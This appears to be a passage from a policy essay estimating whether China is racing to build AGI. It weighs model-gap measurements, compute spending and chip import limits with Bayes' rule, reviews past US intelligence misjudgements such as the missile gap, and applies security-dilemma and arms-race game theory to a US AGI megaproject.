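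Readers disagree about what the passage means. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which need not mean AI improving itself out of control. But the choice of translation doesn't affect the warning about human survival in the same sentence, which is hard to read as routine.

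The article could be evidence for or against racing. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that people who didn't believe in transformative AI would have no reason to fear it, so a warning like this suggests that someone in authority takes AGI seriously. That person might want China to build it first, or might want everyone to be more careful. The rest of the article doesn't settle which. Qing calls for AI to remain under human control, for joint governance through the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and for room for industry to experiment. Qing also attacks export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and does not propose slowing down.

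China might publish this article to encourage restraint in others if it were racing, or out of worry if it were not. The article is fairly good evidence that people close to the leadership have noticed the possibility Aschenbrenner meant when he wrote of the Party "waking up" to AGI, but it should have much less effect on the estimated probability that China is racing.

### How close the laboratories are

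The best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to about the start of 2026, every model that led the index was American. Epoch AI also measured how far the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January 2026. This is roughly a comparison of China with the United States, since most of the leading Chinese models are open and most of the leading American ones are closed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

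Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites one from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites another from Bloomberg's research arm. A third is in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models | 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
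| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | From January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Chinese open-weight and US frontier models | 2026 | 4 months |
| Caixin Global, on Stanford's AI Index | Top Chinese and US models | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, on Bloomberg's research | Chinese and US models | June 2026 | 6% |
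| China Daily | Top Chinese and US models | October 2026 | About 3% |

The percentages are not much use for judging a race. A gap of 2.7 per cent in April cannot have narrowed to a "record low" of 6 per cent in June, so these sources must be measuring different things. The percentages also don't show how long it would take to close a gap of 3 per cent.

Even the estimates in months depend on the method. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would take about seven months to close, but Epoch's direct measurement of the gap is four months. The frontier may have been moving faster than usual in early 2026, in which case 8 points would represent fewer months. Irregular releases also distort the measurement. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US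 Frontier?* that an older American model rarely has exactly the same score as a new Chinese one. An analyst has to either compare the Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, which makes the gap too long or too short, or fit a smooth line through the scores. Four to seven months is a reasonable summary.

On some tests the gap is smaller or gone. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis and first in a test of front-end coding. But all these comparisons cover only released models, and an American laboratory may have a better one that it has not released.

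China is much further behind in computing power. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of about $162 billion each. In early 2025 Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years, which ChinaTalk calls the largest AI infrastructure investment ever by a private Chinese company. That is about $17.5 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average for the four American companies. The Bank of China has promised about $28 billion a year for five years, but that money is also for robotics, new materials and other industries.

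Sources disagree about how much of this is due to a lack of chips. ChinaTalk's Believer blames American export controls for the absence of very large Chinese data centres. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle. The Skeptic thinks China was short of people who believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together, not short of chips. Yang concedes that China still depends on foreign high-end training chips. Zhou suggests that electricity may matter more in future, and Yang counts China's power system, the largest in the world, among the country's main advantages.

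After Washington relaxed its controls on selling the H200, an advanced AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, Brookings reports. This decision is much better evidence of Beijing's intentions than speeches are, because it left Chinese laboratories with less computing power than they could have had. A government trying to reach AGI first within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get. A government preparing for a longer contest might accept slower progress now in return for a supply that Washington could not cut off. The import limits are therefore good evidence against a Chinese attempt to win within a few years, but not against a patient effort to win later.

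Chinese laboratories have made up some of the difference by copying more advanced models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, and that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts told her that copying was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. Brookings agrees, noting that distillation has limits and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

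Copying can bring a laboratory close to the leader but is a poor way to overtake it, because a laboratory that draws level has nothing better left to copy. Yang similarly worries that China is used to "follower-style innovation", improving on methods that others discovered, and he writes that most of the theoretical breakthroughs behind modern AI came from the West. China might still overtake if American companies slowed down, if its spies stole a model more advanced than its own, or if its laboratories found a better method.

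A country four to seven months behind probably has the means to come close, so whether it could overtake the leader affects M, not p. But a gap of a few months may come to mean a larger difference in capability. At the current pace, seven months of progress is about 8 points on Epoch's index. If self-improving AI tripled the pace, it would be about 24.

### Weighing the signs

An example with invented numbers shows how to combine such evidence. An analyst starts with 1,000 possible versions of China that fit what she knows. 300 are racing and 700 are not, so her starting probability, or prior, that China is racing is 0.30.

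She first considers that China has no visible central project to build AGI. Suppose the chance of seeing none is 0.5 if China is racing and 0.95 if it is not. Of the 300 racing Chinas, 150 would show no project, and so would 665 of the other 700. She can rule out the rest. Of the 815 that remain, 150 are racing, so the probability falls to 150/815, or about 0.18.

Next she considers lab leaders' announcements that they want to build AGI. Suppose the chance of such announcements is 0.9 if China is racing and 0.6 if it is not. Then 135 of the 150 racing Chinas remain, along with 399 of the other 665. The probability that China is racing rises to 135/534, or 0.25.

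| Evidence | Chance if racing | Chance if not racing | Probability of racing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | 0.30 |
| No visible central project | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Lab leaders announce AGI aims | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, does the same thing for any numbers. If p is the probability before seeing the evidence, a the chance of the evidence if China is racing and b its chance if China is not, the new probability is:

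pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The absence of a visible project lowers the estimate only moderately because a racing China might hide one. The figure of 0.5 would be right if, for example, every racing China had a central project and half of them managed to conceal it. If analysts would almost certainly notice a project, making the chance of seeing nothing only 0.1, the first step would lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.04. If China could hide a project so well that the chance of seeing nothing was 0.95 whether or not it was racing, the probability would stay at 0.30. An analyst's view of Chinese secrecy therefore strongly affects the estimate, and intelligence agencies have misjudged secret programmes before. A racing China might also have no central project to hide, if the government gave its companies chips and money and told them to build AGI first.

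The lab leaders' announcements raise the estimate less than people might expect because talk of AGI attracts investors and engineers in any country. The announcements also aren't independent evidence, since these leaders work in the same industry, compete for the same investors and read each other's interviews. Once the analyst knows what two or three of them have said, the others add little. Applying the second step separately to Liang, Wu and the heads of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu would wrongly raise the probability from 0.18 to 0.63.

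The announcements are also mainly evidence about companies. Suppose the question were only whether China's leading laboratories are trying to build AGI, and the initial probability were 50 per cent. Announcements that were 90 per cent likely if the laboratories were trying and 10 per cent likely if they were not would raise that probability to 90 per cent. They are much weaker evidence about the government, which may be content to let Liang pursue AGI while it concentrates on factories. ChinaTalk similarly argues that asking whether "China" is racing assumes a unity that does not exist.

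Ministries also have their own aims. An official who puts AGI in a funding programme may be carrying out an order from the top or attaching a fashionable word to projects the ministry already wanted. The top leadership's aims are the hardest to infer but matter most for p, because it can direct chips, electricity and state money to a single effort. The best evidence of its aims is how it uses these resources, and so far it has limited imports of American chips and promoted AI Plus.

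### A defensible range

To estimate p from intent and capability, an analyst can multiply the probability that China's leadership is trying to reach AGI first by the probability that China has the means if it is trying. This avoids assuming that intent and capability are independent. On the evidence above, a doubter could put these probabilities at 0.15 and 0.6, for a p of 0.09. Someone more suspicious could put them at 0.55 and 0.9, for a p of about 0.50. Informed people could therefore defend anything from about 0.1 to 0.5. These limits are judgements, but an estimate far outside them would be hard to defend without ignoring either the absence of a visible project or how close Chinese models have come.

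Most of the spread in p comes from the first probability, intent. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.55 moves p from 0.11 to 0.41 if the second probability is fixed at 0.75. Raising the second from 0.6 to 0.9, with the first fixed at 0.35, moves p only from 0.21 to 0.32. Better evidence about Xi and the people around him would therefore narrow the range much more than better measurements of Chinese models.

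People can also disagree about p because they mean different things by racing. Someone who counts companies that pursue AGI without state direction could reasonably put p well above 0.5, while someone who counts only an all-out effort to win within a few years should put it near the bottom of the range, given the limits on H200 imports. Under the definition used here, the sceptic should not build at any p in the range, but the hawk's choice depends on whether he believes those who doubt that China is racing.

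## How often the US has misjudged rivals' programmes

The 0.1 to 0.5 range for the probability that China is racing assumes that analysts are reading the evidence more or less correctly. Historians can now compare some of American officials' past estimates of secret programmes with what the rivals were really doing, and the officials made large errors, both overestimating and underestimating them.

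### False alarms

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear of a German atomic bomb. Houghton, who compared American intelligence on the German and Soviet bomb programmes, reports that US officials thought Germany was well ahead until 1944. That year General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos mission across Europe with the advancing Allied armies. It captured most of the key German scientists and thousands of research documents, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, recalls that papers from Strasbourg proved in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The German authorities had concluded in 1942 that a bomb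 could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they had funded the work only modestly since.

The Manhattan Project went on anyway and tested its first bomb eight months after the discovery at Strasbourg. By then the weapon was nearly ready and the United States was still at war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

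Nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb in 1942, and facing one without an American bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it might have justified starting the Manhattan Project. But the project continued after the US learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and an AGI megaproject could likewise continue after it turned out to have no Chinese rival.

The next false alarm began at a Soviet air show in 1955. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that what seem to have been the same 10 heavy bombers flew past in different formations and looked like at least 20. American analysts allowed for aircraft under repair and inferred that there might be 40. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that from 1955 to 1957 the intelligence agencies projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had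 more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. Photographs of Soviet factories from U-2 spy planes helped the CIA deflate this "bomber gap" by 1958. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* shows that the forecast of Soviet bombers and tankers for 1960 fell from 400–600 in the 1957 estimate to 100–200 in the 1958 estimate.

By then officials were worried about a "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the agencies forecast that it would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. Figures in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* show that the agencies' later forecasts were lower but still far too high. The table adds the revised estimate of September 1961, from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic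 Missile Forces*.

| Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force's forecast, February 1960 | Agencies' estimate, September 1961 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The Soviet leaders had found their first missile too cumbersome and decided to wait for a better one. The agencies learned this in 1961 from satellite photographs and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. As late as 6 September 1961, according to a memorandum published by the State Department, the agencies' estimates for the middle of that year ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. The new evidence immediately improved their forecasts, and the revised one for mid-1963 was right.

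A CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint describes earlier signs. Roland Inlow, who led the agency's missile analysts, calculated that a programme of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. In early 1960 he reported that nobody had identified any operational launch sites. The Air Force answered that U-2 planes had not yet covered much of the country, but the absence of a visible programme was good evidence that there wasn't one.

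In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, so the agencies had been partly right about his intentions. They also had a recent underestimate to make up for, because inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War had found an Iraqi nuclear programme much more advanced than the agencies had thought.

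### Misses

In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor estimated that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the analysts became more confident and less accurate over the next three years. The July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive) gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

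The National Security Archive recounts that an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up the first sign of the Soviet atomic test on 3 September 1949. The CIA's director argued that his agency had been wrong by only a few months. That is fair if the forecast was mid-1950, but the date the agency considered most probable was almost four years too late. The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, was another shock. It came only nine months after the American one, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

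After overestimating the Soviet missile force during the missile gap, US intelligence agencies went on to underestimate it. In 1964 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Garthoff explains that they had assumed Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, even though the US was deploying more than 1,000 for the same purpose.

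The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden much longer. In 1972 Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug and vaccine organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. American officials became suspicious after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed that explanation. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected to Britain in 1989. At a CIA conference on Garthoff's paper, Stephen Rosen of Harvard still listed the Soviet biological programmes among subjects that needed more study.

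DeepSeek's R1 is a more recent and more debatable case. The company released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment". Investors were surprised, but specialists had less reason to be. In December, DeepSeek had published the model on which it built R1, along with the low cost of its final training run. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek was roughly where one would expect from the trend in falling costs, although he also wanted tighter export controls and had an interest in showing that they had not failed. R1 came four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, a gap at the short end of the range that Epoch AI later measured between American and Chinese models. The surprise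 was about capability and gave no evidence of whether Xi Jinping wanted AGI.

| Case | Main error | What corrected it | Roughly how long the error lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Overrated both intent and capability | Captured papers | 1939–1944 |
| Bomber gap | Overrated intent | U-2 photographs and study of factories | 1955–1958 |
| Missile gap | Overrated intent to deploy early | Satellites and a spy | 1957–1961 |
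| Iraq | Overrated capability | Searches after the invasion | 2002–2004 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Underrated capability | Air samples | 1946–1949 |
| Soviet missile build-up | Underrated intent | Satellite counts of launchers | 1963–1969 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Underrated both | A defector | 1970s–1989 |
| DeepSeek R1 (disputed) | Underrated capability | The model's release | Weeks at most |

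The four false alarms lasted between two and five years. If Washington started a megaproject in 2027 because of a mistaken belief about China, and took as long to correct it, it would discover the mistake between 2029 and 2032. Aschenbrenner expected a government project to be well under way by then, and perhaps finished.

### Why estimates come out too high

When a rival keeps its programme secret, analysts have less evidence and may believe its boasts. Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. Bird and Bird's documents show CIA analysts accepting this as fact four months later.

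Analysts also tend to plan for the worst. Garthoff says they considered this prudent, because an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. In effect, their estimates already allowed for a miss being far worse than a false alarm. A government that applies the break-even rule to such estimates counts the harm of a miss twice. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that China is racing at 0.15 but reports 0.30 to be safe. The hawk's break-even probability is 0.20, which already allows for a miss being four times as bad as a false alarm. He will therefore build, although he would have decided against it had the analyst reported 0.15.

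Some agencies that estimate a rival's strength benefit from alarming estimates. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, expected about 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The political scientist Jack Snyder explains in *Myths of Empire* (1991) how such views can prevail. A few groups, such as armed services and weapons makers, gain a great deal from an exaggerated threat, while the cost is spread over taxpayers who each have little reason to organise against it. The groups often know more about the threat than their critics do. They also trade support for each other's programmes, so the government can end up with a more frightening picture of the world than any one group wanted.

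A megaproject would create another group of this kind. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a US project include a division to track adversaries' progress in AI. The division would be useful, but its budget would depend on the adversaries seeming dangerous. The Alsos mission is a partial counterexample, since it worked for Groves and still reported that Germany had no bomb.

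The Air Force's forecasts were not always the least accurate. In 1964 it forecast 600 to 900 Soviet launchers, which was too low but closer than the other agencies' 400 to 700.

### Why they come out too low

The analysts who missed the Soviet atomic bomb overestimated how much a uranium shortage would hold the programme back. They believed that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore and that Western export controls would keep it from getting more ore or the equipment to process it. Steury argues that they also based their timetable on the Manhattan Project without allowing for what Moscow had learned from spies and published reports, or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

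US analysts had evidence that should have made them raise their estimate of the Soviet Union's uranium ore. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, revealed that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and there was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have so much ore, so they kept their estimate and disregarded the evidence from the calcium. Someone who judges what China can do by counting its imported chips could make the same mistake.

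A rival can hide a programme inside ordinary industry, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme. An AGI effort could be easier to hide than 500 missiles, because a data centre that trains a frontier model looks much like one that serves customers. But unlike biological weapons, it would need an enormous power supply and hundreds of thousands of chips, so Beijing could probably conceal the purpose of a large AI programme more easily than its existence.

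Assuming that a rival thinks as Americans do can lead analysts to overestimate one programme and underestimate another. In the 1950s US analysts expected the Soviet Union to give priority to striking its enemy's homeland, as the US Air Force did. In 1954 they forecast that it would have 850 tanker aircraft for refuelling long-range bombers by 1959, but it acquired about 70. They also expected about 700 medium bombers, which were mainly useful against Europe and Asia, but the Soviet Union built more than twice as many. An American who thinks AGI is the obvious goal might similarly overestimate China's interest in AGI and underestimate what it is doing with factory robots.

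Correcting one error can cause the next. After overestimating Soviet missiles until 1961, US intelligence agencies underestimated them for most of the 1960s. Embarrassment about the underestimates contributed to new alarm in the 1970s, when an outside panel called Team B accused the CIA of complacency. Team B forecast that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, although Rosen thought the exercise was useful because it forced analysts to defend their assumptions.

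### What the cases can tell us about AGI

Four false alarms, three misses and one disputed surprise cannot show how often American estimates are wrong. People remember these cases because the errors were large or had serious consequences, and they rarely remember correct estimates. Garthoff finds that the agencies' counts of existing Soviet forces were generally accurate from the early 1960s. In the late 1940s the CIA also argued, against much opinion in Washington, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, and Steury credits the agency with calming American policy. The cases are also not independent. The bomber and missile gaps involved the same agencies, rival and Air Force within six years, so they are closer to one case than two.

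Most of the cases also concern weapons that someone could eventually count. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) doubts that nuclear weapons are a good guide to AI. She notes that writers have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but the nuclear comparison has become dominant, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear launch or a chief executive who can release a dangerous model. But much of the harm from an AI model comes after its public release, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of that release.

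Anyone can test an open Chinese model on the day it appears, which US analysts could not do with a Soviet missile in 1961. Errors about China's released models should therefore be smaller than the missile gap and be corrected sooner. Errors about its intentions could be larger, because the same chips can train an AGI or run a shopping assistant, while a missile in a silo has an obvious purpose. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told the conference on Garthoff's paper that Soviet intentions had been impossible to know and that trying to estimate them was a trap. Washington can't avoid estimating China's intentions when it considers a megaproject, because the decision depends partly on them.

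### How far to adjust the probability

Garthoff judges that the agencies generally overstated the Soviet threat. This gives only limited reason to lower p, because much of the overstatement concerned how many weapons Moscow would build, while AGI is more like a first atomic bomb, where the question is who builds it and when. US forecasts of when rivals would first build a weapon erred in both directions. Americans expected the German bomb too early and the Soviet one too late. Their forecasts of the first Soviet intercontinental missile were about right until Sputnik, and then much too early.

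The false alarms justify giving less weight to official warnings. Suppose p is 0.25 and an agency then announces that China is racing. If the agency would announce this with probability 0.9 when it was true and 0.1 when it was false, Bayes' rule raises p to 0.75, and even the sceptic should build. If a habit of assuming the worst and an interest in bigger budgets raised the second probability to 0.6, p would rise only to 0.33. An analyst who reaches 0.25 from evidence about chips, budgets and Chinese policy, without relying on such warnings, should not lower that estimate because the Air Force was wrong in 1960.

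The range of p should be wider, though, mainly because China's intent is uncertain. A doubter who remembers the missile gap might lower the probability that China's leaders are trying to reach AGI first from 0.15 to 0.10, which gives 0.06 when multiplied by the 0.6 chance that China has the means. Someone who remembers Biopreparat might raise the probability of intent from 0.55 to 0.65, which gives about 0.59 when multiplied by 0.9. A range of roughly 0.05 to 0.6 is easier to defend than 0.1 to 0.5. It still easily includes the hawk's 0.20 and falls short of the sceptic's 0.67, but by much less than before. A modest change in the sceptic's view of the costs could therefore make her decision depend on China too.

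## How a US megaproject could push China into racing

The break-even rule makes building look better than it is if an American crash programme would push China into racing. Political scientists developed much of the theory of such reactions during the Cold War, when the concern was missiles.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, whether or not Britain planned to use it that way. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British correctly saw it as a weapon against them, but they often overlooked the threat that their own ships posed to Germany.

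Jervis argues that the strength of this security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. To assess the first, he asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, and whether it does better to strike first or to wait.

| Jervis's four worlds | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
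|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive steps look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but states can often be safe together |
| Offensive and defensive steps look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

For AGI, the first variable depends on whether the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If it would, a country could protect itself only by getting there first. But the loser of the race might still be fairly safe. Jervis treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence, because a country that can always retaliate need not match every weapon its rival builds. If Chinese missiles would still deter a United States that had AGI, China would not need to win the race.

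The second variable looks worse. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside either way. Moving the researchers to a secret site would give Beijing even less evidence to judge by. Guarding model weights against thieves is more clearly defensive, like building a fort, but Jervis points out that forts can help an aggressor too. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister said that once his country had fortified its western border, the states of central Europe would change their policies because they would see that France could not come to their aid. Beijing might see a well-guarded American laboratory the same way if Washington had said that the work inside was meant to secure dominance.

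An AGI project therefore probably belongs in the top row of the table. Advocates usually believe that the first AGI will be decisive, which would put the project in the top left, where the danger of provoking a rival is greatest. That belief would make a megaproject seem as threatening to Beijing as it seems urgent to Washington.

Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Jervis thinks the dilemma comes mainly from this fear of what happens to the side that holds back. A state can wait to see what its rival does only if it can survive being behind for a while. Otherwise it has to act on the first ambiguous sign.

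### Fearful rivals and greedy ones

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compare two opposite ways, described earlier by Jervis, in which states bring trouble on themselves. In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, expecting it to give way, but the other becomes frightened or angry and arms instead. The first state concludes that it was too mild and becomes harsher, so two countries with only small differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions and expects gratitude, but its rival takes them as a sign of weakness, demands more, and may ignore a serious warning later.

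A megaproject could start a race that neither side wanted if China's leaders mainly fear American domination. But if they mainly want to dominate others, holding back could give them time to catch up, and building would be the safer policy. Jervis, known for his warnings about spirals of mutual fear, also says that sensitivity to them can mislead. British leaders in the 1930s thought such fear had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, which helped lead to a war that devastated Europe.

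The MIT notes list conditions under which concessions are dangerous, and two of them apply to AGI. China is strong, and strong states are more likely to think a concession was a response to their threats. An advantage in AI is also cumulative, because whoever gains some can use it to gain more. But not building the megaproject would be a very small concession, and even a greedy China would have little reason to see it as surrender, since American companies would keep developing frontier models and Washington would keep restricting chips.

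### When neither side knows which kind it faces

Misjudgement and prejudice can cause a spiral, but fully rational governments can get into one too. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) analysed an arms race in which each state is unsure of the other's aims, and showed that a build-up can give a rational rival reason to be more afraid. Some states in his model are greedy and others only seek security. Greedy states have more reason to arm, so arming is evidence of greed.

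Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 0.4 probability that Washington seeks domination. Beijing thinks the probability of a US megaproject is 0.9 if Washington seeks domination and 0.5 if it only wants to be safe. By Bayes' rule, a launch raises Beijing's estimate from 0.4 to 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55. If Washington considers a megaproject and decides against it, the estimate falls to 0.04/0.34, or about 0.12, because a US seeking domination would be unlikely to hold back.

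*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) shows how fear can spread even if greed is rare. Two countries each decide whether to arm without knowing what the other will do. Each has its own cost of arming, c, which the other doesn't know. A country that arms alone gains μ, which represents greed. If only the other arms, it loses a larger amount, d, which represents fear. A country whose c is below μ arms regardless of what it expects the other to do. If c is between μ and d, it prefers to arm only if the other does.

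Suppose a country gains μ = 1 by arming when its rival doesn't and loses d = 12 by holding back when its rival arms. Its cost of arming, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. One country in ten has a cost below 1 and arms out of greed. A country with a cost of 2 would prefer peace, but it knows there is a 0.1 chance that its rival is greedy. If it holds back, it expects to lose 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. If it arms, it bears the cost of 2 but has a 0.9 chance of gaining 1, so it expects to lose only 1.1. It therefore arms, and so does every other country with a cost below 2.1. The chance of facing an armed rival is now at least 0.21, which is enough to make countries with costs up to 3.3 arm as well. The limit then rises to 4.6, 6.1, 7.7 and 9.5, and after that every country arms. An arms race is certain even though nine countries in ten would have preferred that neither side armed.

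The result depends heavily on d. If d is 9, the process stops when half of all countries arm, and if d is 6, it stops when a fifth do. For AGI, d is the harm to a country that holds back while its rival builds, so American speeches saying that the first AGI will decide who runs the world give Beijing a reason to think d is large.

The model assumes that the two countries choose once and at the same time, whereas China could watch an American project for years before responding. It also leaves out communication, which can help prevent a race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that exchanging non-binding messages could reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, as long as truly aggressive governments were rare enough. In their solution, fairly tough governments choose to sound tough because they badly want to know what the other side will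 do. Friendly messages then come only from the mildest governments and the few aggressive ones, so the mild ones can risk trusting each other. But Baliga and Sjöström's 2011 paper shows that messages from a third party can make matters worse by increasing both sides' fears. An American company or politician might do this by insisting that war or a race is inevitable.

Baliga (2023), in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, notes that fear sometimes causes escalation and sometimes deterrence. If China's leaders thought that two rushed programmes would probably end in loss of control, and that this would be worse than coming second, an American megaproject might persuade them to stay out of the race. But they would have to accept second place in what Washington was calling the most important technology in history.

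### From announcement to race

The first step would be the announcement. Beijing would learn of the project early, because Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars for it and Washington could hardly keep that secret. The project's stated purpose would affect how Beijing judged Washington's aims. Suppose the probability that an America that only wanted to be safe would announce a project to achieve dominance were 0.2 instead of 0.5. In the example above, the announcement would then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington seeks domination to 0.75.

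China's leaders would then have to interpret the megaproject. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, recorded shortly before Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington in September 2026, the podcaster Nathan Labenz describes two weeks of conversations in China. Educated people there told him that the US campaign against the telecoms company Huawei and the later chip controls were both meant to keep China down. They connected this with the "century of humiliation", when foreign powers invaded a technologically weaker China. He can't recall anyone describing AI as a race, but he thinks American talk of a race "sets off their alarm bells". All his sources are anonymous, and people meeting a friendly American visitor have reasons to sound peaceful.

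Next, the leadership would have to change its priorities, which could happen quickly. Labenz cites Matt Sheehan's observation that people throughout the system can quote a speech by Xi to support their own plans. If Xi called for China to reach AGI first, every ministry, province and laboratory that wanted money for AGI could quote him in asking for it.

Pooling chips and people would be slower. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, Alvin Wang Graylin writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The state therefore has some of the means to direct a joint effort. But Chinese engineers described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best, and training frontier models still depends largely on Nvidia-class hardware that Chinese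 companies use through partners abroad. Washington could try to cut off that access. The podcast Your Undivided Attention likewise describes chip controls as a serious limit on any Chinese Manhattan Project.

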